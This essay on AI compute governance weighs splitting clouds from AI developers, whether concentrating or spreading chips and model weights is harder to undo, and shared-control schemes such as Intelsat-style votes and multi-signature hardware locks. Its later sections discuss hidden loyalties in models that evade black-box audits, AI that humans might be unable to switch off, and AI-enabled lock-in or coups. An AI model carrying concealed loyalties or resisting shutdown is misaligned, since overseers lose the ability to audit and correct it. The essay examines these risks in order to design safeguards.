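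Interoperability would probably make little difference to racing. The "egress fees" that cloud companies charge for moving data out are already small for a model. One with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, so moving it would cost $180 at a typical list price of nine cents a gigabyte. From 12 January 2027, the EU's Data Act will forbid cloud companies to charge customers for switching, but frontier developers depend on their providers because of long contracts, scarce chips and software written for particular hardware. If interoperability rules did make switching easy, a customer cut off unfairly would suffer less harm, but a dangerous customer could also recover more quickly from a justified shutdown.

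### Separating clouds from models

If Google gave up its cloud and kept DeepMind, there would still be five leading American developers, so the separation would not directly add to the racing pressure. It would also do little to spread ownership of compute. At first, the new cloud company would probably have the same shareholders as Google, just as AT&T's shareholders received shares in all seven regional companies when AT&T was broken up.

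The main safety benefit would be better oversight. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips, accounted for about 48% of the compute used by the five developers. If DeepMind also rented its chips, the renters' share would rise to about 74%. More of the leading developers' work would then run on machines whose owners could report a suspicious training run without exposing a laboratory of their own. Aguirre suggests that unbundling, which governments have used in electricity and railways, could help with this kind of third-party reporting.

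Ramzanali's proposal names only Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A rule aimed at those three would leave the same conflict of interest at SpaceX, which develops its own models and rents compute to Anthropic. Defining the rule by what a company does would avoid this problem but also force Meta to give up data centres it built mainly for itself.

A cloud company that owned no shares in AI developers would have less reason to protect any one model. If Amazon stopped serving Anthropic over a safety problem, its shares in Anthropic could lose value, whereas a cloud company without such shares would lose only the revenue from that customer. A law separating cloud companies from AI developers would have to cover minority stakes, because a ban on owning a developer outright would not affect Amazon's stake in Anthropic.

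AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* supports separation for almost the opposite reason to Narechania and Sitaraman's. It argues for less competition between developers, so that they feel less need to race, but against one company controlling the whole supply chain. In its example, five companies each have a monopoly on one stage: making chips, writing operating systems, collecting data, training models, or adapting them for use. If any of the five became alarmed, it could make further progress harder for the others, although it probably couldn't stop them completely.

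Suppose each company has an independent 30% chance of holding back when AI starts to look dangerous. If one company controlled all five stages, the chance that anyone held back would be 30%. With five companies, one at each stage, it would be 83%. But if each stage had three competitors, all three at some stage would have to hold back to slow the industry, and the chance of that would be only 13%. By this logic, TSMC could slow the industry much more effectively than any one cloud company, whether or not that cloud company was independent.

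Separation could make security a little worse. Google now controls the chips, the buildings and the models, and Aguirre thinks integrated companies may be better placed to meet strict cybersecurity standards. After a separation, two companies would have to agree on who protects what. At first, though, the same engineers would protect the same machines, so the added risk might be small. Separate companies could adopt common security features for their hardware, but Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua warn in Verfassungsblog's *Compute and Antitrust* (2022) that a badly designed agreement could exclude newcomers and breach competition law.

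Google would keep its advertising business, so it could still pay for DeepMind's safety research. But DeepMind would have to rent compute at whatever price the new cloud company charged everyone else. If that price rose, safety experiments would compete with profitable products for more expensive compute. The terms of the separation could require the developer to spend a minimum share of its compute on safety, though a regulator would have to decide which experiments count.

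### Would independent clouds attract more racers?

Google now has a reason to save chips for DeepMind. An independent cloud company that earned money only from renting out chips would not, and would want as many large customers as it could get. It might offer chips to a start-up that wanted to reach the frontier. If it rented half of DeepMind's chips to another customer, that customer would have more compute than SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. Separation would not immediately create a new frontier developer, but it could lead to a sixth within a few years.

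This objection is plausible, but the chip shortage weakens it. Cloud providers already rent out nearly all the computing capacity they can, even to competitors. DeepMind could also outbid the start-up, and an independent Google cloud might come to depend on a few very large customers, as CoreWeave did.

Advocates of separation can also reply that a government could still regulate the new companies. Ramzanali proposes divestment and identity checks as a package, and the Open Markets Institute wants a permanent regulator. A law could, for example, require every provider to get approval before renting out enough compute for a new frontier training run. The AT&T settlement similarly combined separation with lasting duties, which a judge enforced for twelve years.

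This reply works only if the regulation takes effect no later than the separation. In the United States, a court could order a break-up under existing antitrust law, but requiring approval for large training runs would probably need a new statute, and the Trump administration has rejected calls for AI regulation. If a government separated the clouds but postponed the safety rules, racing could increase without any added oversight.

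### Splitting one company in two

Belfield argues that compute is better suited to a breakup than talent is, because a regulator can assign whole data centres to each new company, whereas employees can leave for whichever company they prefer. Splitting Google's share of the world's AI compute in half would reduce the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the five largest owners from at least 1,150 to about 840. Splitting all five owners in half would reduce it to about 580.

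Splitting clouds this way would improve resilience. In October 2025, mistakes at Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds disrupted banks, airlines and messaging services. If a cloud were split into two companies with separate systems, one mistake would affect fewer customers. Customers would also have another provider to choose from. But a developer whose provider refused to host a dangerous project could more easily find another that would, so AI Impacts' reasoning counts against this kind of split.

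Splitting an AI developer in two immediately adds a competitor to the AI race. Both halves could start with a frontier model, because a company can copy its model's weights. If a regulator divided DeepMind's compute equally and each half's compute grew fourfold a year, each would have as much as DeepMind had before the split within six months. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, adding a sixth team raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 67%.

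Splitting a company in two would make oversight somewhat harder, because inspectors would have another laboratory to visit and another set of secret methods to understand. A thief would have two places to steal the same model from. Each half would also need its own security staff and safety team, and many of those costs would be no lower for a smaller company. A safety group of 100 people might become two groups of 50 that spent much of their time repeating each other's tests.

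In return, one more company would be able to resist a developer that abused its power. If each rival had an independent 70% chance of failing to stop the abuser, the chance that they all failed would fall from 24% with five developers to 17% with six. But the two halves of the split company would not be independent, because they would begin with the same model and methods, and their staff would be former colleagues. If someone had hidden a loyalty in that model before the split, both halves would inherit it.

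## Which is harder to undo, spreading compute or concentrating it?

A government that regrets breaking up a company can let the pieces merge again, as happened with AT&T, but it can't take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Opponents of spreading AI argue that it is safer to hold back when in doubt, because a capability can't be recalled once it has spread. Advocates reply that whoever holds concentrated power can use it to stop others from taking it away. Each side is only partly right, because chips are easier to take back than weights, and a company's market share is easier to take back than a government's control of an automated army.

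### How long chips stay useful

Rented compute is the easiest to take back, because the provider can end the contract. If someone owns the chips, a government has to find and seize them, or wait until they are obsolete.

Chips could take a long time to wear out. Experts told CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) that a chip can train large language models for 18 months to three years, then do lighter work for several more. Some critics of the industry say that chips wear out completely within three years. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced that claim to an anonymous investor's post quoting an unnamed Google engineer. He points instead to Titan, an American supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs. In the best-cooled part of the machine, over 95% of the GPUs survived for three years. After six years, survival there ranged from just over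 60% to over 90%, depending on a GPU's position.

Newer chips may last even longer. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that a research cluster in Illinois replaced only 0.36% of its A100 chips a year and 0.82% of its H100s. The H100 figure covers just 146 days, however, and *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) found that the cluster's newly installed H100s were only about 20% utilised. The chips also needed regular attention, with each machine out of action for an average of seven minutes a day. Cui and colleagues estimate that a large system would need 5–20% spare capacity to cover failures. With good technicians and some spare machines, an owner cut off from the manufacturer could keep going for years.

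Owners usually retire chips because newer ones are more profitable. An old chip becomes worthless to a business when its electricity and cooling cost more than its work earns, according to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025). The A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, was still far from that point in September 2026. By Zeoli's figures, it cost about $0.40 an hour to run and rented for $1.02 to $1.58. CoreWeave has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. A government or criminal group that doesn't need to make a profit could use its chips for even longer.

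If suppliers refuse to sell a country any more chips, its share of the world's compute will shrink fairly quickly as the total grows. A seller that regrets spreading chips can therefore undo much of the effect on the balance of power just by not selling more.

As chips age, their owners fall behind the frontier, but this doesn't undo the effect of spreading compute on dangers that need only a fixed level of capability. Better software can make an old chip more useful. Analysts cited by Fortune (2025) said it had made the A100 two to three times as fast as at launch. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, 1,000 H100e could in three years do work that would take 27,000 today. Their owner would be far behind the frontier but might be able to do more harm than before.

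### Why nobody can recall a model

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of a language model called WizardLM 2, then withdrew them because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. Several people had already copied the model and put it back online, according to Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment*. Windows Report's *Microsoft's efforts to take down the unrefined WizardLM 2 go in vain* found copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and a link to one on the project's own chat channel. A commercial host, DeepInfra, later offered a smaller version. Nothing suggests that the model did serious harm, but Microsoft could not have recalled it even if it had been dangerous.

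Even widespread cooperation might not remove every copy of a model. If 10,000 people had downloaded it and each had a 99.9% chance of deleting it on request, about ten copies would probably remain, and anyone who kept one could share it with everyone else.

A developer can't reliably fix a published model, because users can keep the old version or remove the safeguards from the new one. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 online repositories of open-weight models that people had altered to weaken their safety training. In its tests, unmodified models complied with an average of 19.2% of unsafe prompts, and the altered models complied with substantially more.

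Know-how is also hard to take back once people have published it, though unpublished skills can disappear. By the 2000s, the United States no longer knew how to make Fogbank, a material in some of its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left. Working out the process again took years. People with a published model's weights can use it without knowing how its developers made it, so losing that knowledge would do little to remove the model from use.

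Scarce chips limit how many copies of a published model people can run, but that is a poor substitute for recalling the model if a single copy can do the damage.

A model whose weights stay private is much easier to withdraw. When the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could switch it off for every customer. A developer that keeps its weights private can also publish them later, but it can't take them back once they are published.

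### When concentration can last

A company can lose a lead in the AI market fairly quickly. OpenAI had the best public model when it released GPT-4 in 2023 but had lost that lead by October 2026, and Meta fell behind despite its huge stock of chips. Ownership of compute may last longer than a lead in models. But governments can still tax, regulate or break up the owners, at least while the owners depend on courts and police they don't control.

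Political control could be much harder to reverse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes between catastrophes that humanity can recover from and ones that permanently prevent recovery. It puts a totalitarian regime that nobody could remove in the second group, along with human extinction.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden and co-authors, considers whether such a regime is possible. They define lock-in as an event after which far fewer long-term futures remain likely. They identify four common reasons why governments have fallen or changed course: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology that favours new values, and rebellion. For example, foreign armies ended Hitler's regime after 12 years, though he had called it a thousand-year empire.

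AGI could weaken all four. A regime that dominated the world would have no foreign enemies. It could store its aims in AI systems that don't age, keep copies in many places, and restore any system whose aims seemed to have changed. It could decide which new technologies to allow. And if AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, it could survive even if every human supporter deserted it.

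The regime might also use AI to watch everyone. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that eight A100s, which then rented for about $10 an hour, may do at least as much computation as a human brain. At that price, a full-time AI watcher for every person in the world would cost about $88,000 per person a year, or $700 trillion in total, several times the world's annual output. A 100-fold fall in price would reduce the total to $7 trillion. By Zeoli's figures, eight A100s still rented for $8 to $13 an hour in 2026, so the price has been slow to fall. But a regime could spend far less by watching only people who might be able to build weapons or a rival AI.

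Finnveden and his co-authors claim that lock-in would be feasible, not that it is likely. They are fairly confident that such a regime could preserve its aims and defeat its opponents, but less sure that anyone could build AI systems that stayed loyal for millions of years. Removing just one cause of instability might achieve little. They mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky chose lock-in as one of the weakest points in his own argument that AI could make this the most important century in history.

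However, a regime could be a disaster without lasting a million years, and it could become permanent without planning to from the start. It might first use AI to secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to make itself harder to remove, so there might never be an obvious last moment to stop it. Its aging chips would weaken it only if someone else controlled the supply of new ones.

### The value of being able to change your mind

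Economists can put a value on keeping a choice open. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher argued that uncertainty about environmental damage can be a reason to restrict development, even for people who don't mind taking risks. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that a country could preserve or clear for farming. If the country preserves the forest, it can still clear it later, but once it clears the forest, it can't get the original back.

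Suppose farming would be worth 100. The forest has a 40% chance of containing plants worth 200 and is otherwise worth nothing, so its expected value is 80. If the country had to decide for ever today, it should clear the forest. But if it could first find out what the plants were worth, it would preserve the forest in the good case and farm the land in the bad one:

0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 100 = 140

Waiting to learn more is worth 140 and clearing the forest at once is worth 100, so the chance to wait and learn is worth 40. The country should wait if waiting costs less than that.

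This reasoning supports waiting before publishing a powerful model's weights, because the developer can test the model, learn more about its dangers and still publish it later. But waiting only helps if the developer learns something, and rivals may not wait. The option to publish also belongs to the developer, who may never use it. If a company holds back its model and becomes so powerful that nobody can make it share, society has lost an option by waiting. Forethought similarly argues that the first project to build AGI could later give power back to others, but only if it chose to.

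The OECD describes a similar problem in climate policy. A government that waits for better evidence avoids spending money it can't recover, but irreversible warming may occur in the meantime. With AI, publishing weights too early and letting one group become too powerful could both be permanent mistakes. The value of waiting then depends on which mistake we are losing the chance to avoid more quickly.

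### How the comparison can flip

A simple formula makes the disagreement easier to see:

expected loss = chance of error × harm × chance of failing to reverse it

Suppose spreading AI and concentrating it each have a 30% chance of being a mistake, and either mistake would do 100 units of harm if nobody reversed it. If people have a 20% chance of reversing the spread, the expected loss from spreading AI is 0.3 × 100 × 0.8, or 24 units. If they have a 60% chance of reversing concentration, the expected loss from concentrating it is 0.3 × 100 × 0.4, or 12 units, so concentration is the safer choice in this example.

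The answer changes if AI makes the powerful harder to remove.

| Chance of reversing concentration | Expected loss from concentrating | Expected loss from spreading |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 24 |
| 40% | 18 | 24 |
| 20% | 24 | 24 |
| 10% | 27 | 24 |
| 0% | 30 | 24 |

If the chance of reversing concentration started at 60% and fell by a third every year, concentration would be the worse mistake within three years. A policy of concentrating AI now and spreading it later could therefore fail even if it looked better at the start, because the chance to spread it might be gone by then.

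Reversibility may also matter less than the chance of error and the harm an error would do. With the original reversal chances of 20% and 60%, spreading AI is the better choice if its chance of error multiplied by its harm is less than half the same product for concentration. People who worry mostly about dictatorship could easily believe that it is, and people who worry mostly about engineered viruses could easily believe the opposite. The OECD mentions a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of keeping options open mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

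The formula also assumes that a successful reversal undoes all the harm. If someone used a model to start a pandemic, deleting the model afterwards would not revive the people who had died. If half the harm happens before anyone can respond, the expected losses rise to 27 for spreading and 21 for concentrating, so the gap between them shrinks from 12 to 6.

### Encryption and the atomic bomb

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email too strongly for governments to read easily. It soon spread abroad, even though American law treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case in January 1996. By then MIT Press had printed the program's code as a book, because the export rules did not cover books. The Clinton administration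 also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls but given the government a way to listen. Few people wanted it, and in 2000 the United States lifted most of its restrictions on exporting encryption.

The government was right that it could not recall encryption once it had spread, but most people probably wouldn't want it recalled. Criminals use encryption to hide from the police, but everyone who banks or shops online also relies on it. An irreversible choice can still be the right one, although it does more harm if it turns out to be a mistake.

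Export restrictions on encryption also did lasting damage. Software companies complied by building deliberately weak encryption into products for export. In 2015, 15 years after the rules had changed, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using it.

The early history of the atomic bomb is better evidence about concentration. In June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed giving an international authority control of the world's uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants. No country could veto punishment for violations, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. A United Nations commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining,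 but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, ending an American monopoly that had lasted four years. The United States had not used its bombs to stop the Soviet Union from catching up, and Soviet spies had stolen details of the design. This counts against the idea that concentrated power always defends itself. But the United States needed soldiers to fight and voters to support a war, and a government with loyal AI systems might not need either.

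The bomb's later spread was only partly reversible. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the warheads they inherited from the Soviet Union. South African scientists still knew how a bomb works, but nobody can build one without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Governments can count and guard those materials, as they can with AI chips. Published model weights are more like the encryption software PGP, which anyone can copy, although running the weights takes much better computers.

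### What to do about chips, weights and institutions

The difficulty of undoing mistakes is a fairly weak reason to oppose spreading chips. As long as a few companies make nearly all the best chips, they or their governments can stop supplying an owner who turns out to be dangerous, and that owner will fall behind. Cutting off an owner would be easier if the chips were leased rather than sold. The case for caution is stronger if an owner could do something permanent within a year or two, or was close to making competitive chips of its own. Caution also makes sense for chips that could run dangerous models anyone can already download, because those chips may work for another six years or more.

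For weights, the same reasoning favours testing before publication and a delay long enough for defenders to prepare, but not permanent secrecy. It applies more strongly to the first open model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon than to a model that is weaker than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and has no special skills. Kimi K3.1 Pro is already public, so publishing the weaker model adds little to what people can already get.

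How easily an institution's power can be undone depends mainly on who could still remove the people in charge. The power of a dominant company that can lose a court case is easier to undo than that of a small state agency whose AI systems control the police. Governments therefore have the most reason to act against concentrated power before AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, even if they are unsure how likely abuse is.

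Putting a time limit on power could help. Forethought suggests starting a government-led AGI project under a temporary arrangement, with a binding promise to renegotiate after a certain number of years. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, started that way in the 1960s. But if the AGI project's managers refused to renegotiate, the other parties would need enough power to make them.

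## Can control be shared without spreading the hardware?

Governments could keep AI chips in a few large data centres but divide the authority over them. Inspectors would have few sites to visit, and no single company or state could use the machines as it liked. This only works if the people who hold the machines can't ignore the others who share authority over them.

### Four rights over the same chips

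An owner of compute normally has four rights, which a law or contract can give to different people:

- To own the chips, which includes selling them and keeping the profits.
- To allocate them, by deciding whose jobs run and in what order.
- To inspect them, by finding out what they are doing.
- To stop them, by halting one job or the whole cluster.

Some proposals would share mainly one of these rights. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* would encourage people in many countries to buy shares in AI companies, with some protection against government confiscation. Unless the shares carried real votes, their owners would profit from the chips without deciding how they are used. Equal-service duties limit cloud companies' right to allocate, and embedded evaluators have a right to inspect, but only while the developer lets them stay. The White House accord gives outsiders even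 less. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the companies' audit reports or can punish the companies.

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that governments should create an international inspection body instead of trying to build AI together. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes that a citizens' assembly, independent of developers and governments, decide how fast AI should advance. The assembly would need someone else to enforce its decisions.

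### Intelsat

Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, shared all four rights to some degree. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964. They invested money, paid for the service and received a return, while a private American company managed the system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that votes depended on expected telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1% of the votes at first and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%.

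The United States could block any decision. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% of the votes from other members, so the Europeans could block those by acting together. For budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them permanently.

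The United States had the technology to build a satellite system without its allies. It stayed in the shared system, Intelsat, partly because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to accept ground stations. In 1973 it even accepted a 40% cap on its share of the votes. After the Cold War the United States had less reason to support Intelsat, which also faced competition from undersea cables, and the members privatised the organisation in 2001.

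Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model to AI. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban other frontier training in their countries unless the project approved it. The United States would have 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would have 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals, though only countries could vote.

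A simple majority would settle most questions, apparently including the everyday allocation of compute, so the United States could decide them alone. Releasing a model, publishing its weights or changing whom it obeys would need two-thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders. The United States or any four founders could therefore block any major decision.

The founders' veto matters more than the two-thirds rule. If companies bought the whole 23% and nobody could vote those shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. It would meet the two-thirds rule on its own, but would still need five other founders to agree.

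Several measures would discourage the United States from leaving and taking the project with it. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require the consent of six founders. The Netherlands could also threaten to withhold ASML's chipmaking machines. But Taiwan, the home of TSMC, would not be a founder, because Forethought wants to make it easier for China to join. Forethought calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

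### CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for sharing control without spreading the hardware. Each member country sends a scientific and a political delegate, according to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, and a treaty secures CERN's funding for the long term. Each country has one vote however much it pays, and most decisions need only a simple majority, so even Germany, which pays the most, cannot block them alone.

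Members can leave CERN if they give notice, as Spain did in 1969 before rejoining in 1983. A country that leaves loses its say over machines on the French-Swiss border. That loss would deter the United States less in an AI project, because many of the machines would probably be on American soil.

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage supports a "CERN for AI" that would pool the resources of many countries and companies in one civilian project, possibly at several sites. *Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes a mainly European version that could include Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Two expert boards would advise the project, but the member countries would make the final decisions. Without the United States, no member would dominate the project, but the project would have no authority over the American developers that have most of the compute.

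The United States would be unlikely to join on CERN's terms of one vote per country, since smaller countries could outvote it on the use of its own chips. Forethought also considers equal votes undemocratic in a global project, because about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States.

### Requiring several signatures

Sharing control of a cluster day to day requires a way to stop one party from starting a large job alone. Suppose nine countries agree that any job above 10²⁶ operations needs approval from six of them. They could write this into the operator's contract, and the operator's software would block the job until six countries had approved it. Cloud companies already deny compute to some customers, so Ansari rates this kind of access control as ready to use. But an operator willing to break the contract could start the job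 anyway.

Hardware could enforce the same rule with digital signatures:

1. The developer submits a request that names the model, the number of chips and the amount of compute.
2. Each country that approves signs the request with a secret key that only it holds.
3. A security processor attached to each chip checks that six of the nine signatures are valid.
4. The processor lets the chips do the approved amount of work and then stops them.

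The number of signatures matters. In the table, each country has an independent 20% chance of approving an abusive job and a 90% chance of approving a legitimate one.

| Signatures needed | Chance that an abusive job goes ahead | Chance that a legitimate job goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20% | 90% |
| 5 of 9 | 2.0% | 99.9% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.3% | 99.2% |
| 9 of 9 | less than 0.001% | 39% |

Requiring six of the nine signatures works far better here than trusting one country, but requiring all nine would block most legitimate work. A switch that any one of the nine could use has a similar problem, because if each had a 2% chance of misusing it in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 17%.

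Nobody has built a prototype of the hardware version. Ansari gives it the lowest of four readiness ratings, "speculative", and notes that designers still have to decide who chooses the signatories and what happens when one doesn't answer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed plan, which is to seal each chip in an enclosure with a processor that monitors everything going in and out. If someone broke the seal, the device would erase its keys and could also destroy the chip. A group of states would have to sign any change to the rules.

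Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but say high security could take several years. A country that makes chips could still leave the arrangement gradually by producing some without the device. The device also couldn't distinguish a customer looking for software flaws to repair from one looking for flaws to exploit. The device would be easier to build if governments only wanted to verify what chips had done. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an enclosure would then only need to show that someone had opened it.

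*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends working on simpler methods at the same time, such as licences that a chip can check offline. Ansari describes a version that cuts a chip to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires, but hardware off-switches also need more research.

The longer a licence lasts, the more computing a thief or a rogue government could do before it expires. Petrie and colleagues mention three months as a possible interval between compulsory updates. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, a cluster of 300,000 H100e could perform about 9 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, enough for nine training runs at the 10²⁶ threshold. With weekly licences, it could not finish one. But weekly licences would also let whoever issues them shut down a hospital's or a rival's chips within days.

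### Safeguards against insiders

Even a cluster with a rightful owner and a legal purpose could help someone seize power. One safeguard is to limit how many AI workers a person can command alone. For any job that used more than a set share of its chips, a developer could require a second approval from someone outside that person's chain of command. The share would have to be small, because if OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could do the work of 7 million people, even 1% of the chips would give one person the labour of 70,000.

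In *Could a company overpower nations*, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra suggests two other rules. Companies would have to sell outsiders any model they use internally, so nobody could keep the best one secret. They would also have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls to stop the chief executive from secretly retraining them. Outsiders would verify that companies followed both rules. The first rule could conflict with other safety measures. For example, it might have forced Anthropic to sell Mythos to everyone, despite the model's skill at finding software flaws.

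Audits could look for hidden loyalties, but *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors who see only a model's answers can miss a loyalty that affects its behavior in few situations. Auditors would therefore need access to the training data and the weights, which companies and armies guard closely.

AI systems could also refuse unlawful orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should refuse to act illegally even when doing so would benefit the people they work for. The threat of punishment might not make them obey the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that an AI agent may have very different motives from a person's, and that humans might be unable to switch off a very capable one. Developers would have to design agents to obey the law even when nobody could punish them.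 If they succeeded, an army of AI systems might refuse a coup leader's orders, as human soldiers might.

### Three attempts to abuse power

The table shows how well these safeguards would work against a company head who wants a private advantage, a government that seizes a cluster on its territory, and members of a shared project who collude.

| Safeguard | Company head | Government seizure | Colluding members |
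|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat-style votes and divided weights | Strong, because the company is only a contractor | Protects stored weights, but not chips | Fails if six founders agree |
| CERN-style equal votes | Strong, for the same reason | Little help against a host country | Fails if a majority agrees |
| Several approvals, by contract | Helps if the operator obeys | Fails | Fails if enough signatories agree |
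| Several approvals, in hardware | Strong, once it exists | Helps if foreigners hold enough keys | Fails if enough signatories agree |
| Limits on commanding AI workers | Helps if outsiders enforce them | Fails, because the government can replace the managers | Helps only if someone outside the group must approve |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Help, but may miss narrow ones | Little help, because the loyalty is open | Help if the auditors are independent |
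| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Helps unless the head can retrain it | Helps until the government retrains it or changes the law | Helps if the plan is illegal |

A company head is easier to restrain than a government, because the police and courts can still intervene. A government can remove that check by changing the law. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. An AI system that simply followed current law would then have obeyed him. A better system might give more weight to constitutional limits and independent courts, but its developers would have to decide in advance which legal changes it should refuse to recognise.

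Hardware locks might at least give other countries time to respond. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had more than a thousand nuclear warheads on its territory but not the codes to launch them. It might eventually have bypassed the locks, but it could not use the weapons immediately. A government that seized locked chips would be in a similar position if the keys were abroad.

Collusion is harder to prevent, because the rules give power to the people who are abusing it. In Forethought's project, the United States and its four closest intelligence partners would make up five of the six founders needed. Forethought thinks a coalition of democracies is unlikely to turn authoritarian, since each member would fear losing power to the others and few democratic leaders want a dictatorship. This is a reasonable argument about how the members would treat each other, but it gives weaker protection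 to the rest of the world, which would have far fewer votes and a promise that the project would respect its sovereignty.

### When the holder ignores the rules

Advocates of distributed compute can object that these rights exist only on paper. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Forethought acknowledges that the head of a company with AGI might collude with the board or stop obeying it.

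Owners can also lose control of an asset to the government of the country where it sits. In 1956, Egypt took over the Suez Canal from a company whose largest shareholder was the British government. Britain, France and Israel invaded but withdrew under American pressure, and Egypt kept the canal. Egypt later compensated the shareholders, but they never regained the right to run the canal. A host government could do the same to a shared AI cluster, and a research commons would be equally exposed. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) draws on Elinor Ostrom's studies of shared fisheries and forests, in which lasting arrangements tended to be ones that outside governments did not challenge.

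Defenders of shared control can reply that scattered hardware is not safe from seizure either. In 1933 the US government ordered Americans to hand in most of their gold coins and bars, which were spread over millions of households. Data centres would be much easier to find than gold. A rich company might not need force, since it could offer small owners more for their chips than they could earn by using them.

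Scattering chips within one country is therefore a weak defence against that country's government. Placing them in several countries helps more, and would also make shared rights somewhat easier to enforce. If the United States seized its half of the chips in Forethought's project, the other eight founders would still have the rest. Any six of them could unlock the weights, while the United States would need help from five of them. But most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and a US government that had broken the treaty could use private companies' chips there to train its own model.
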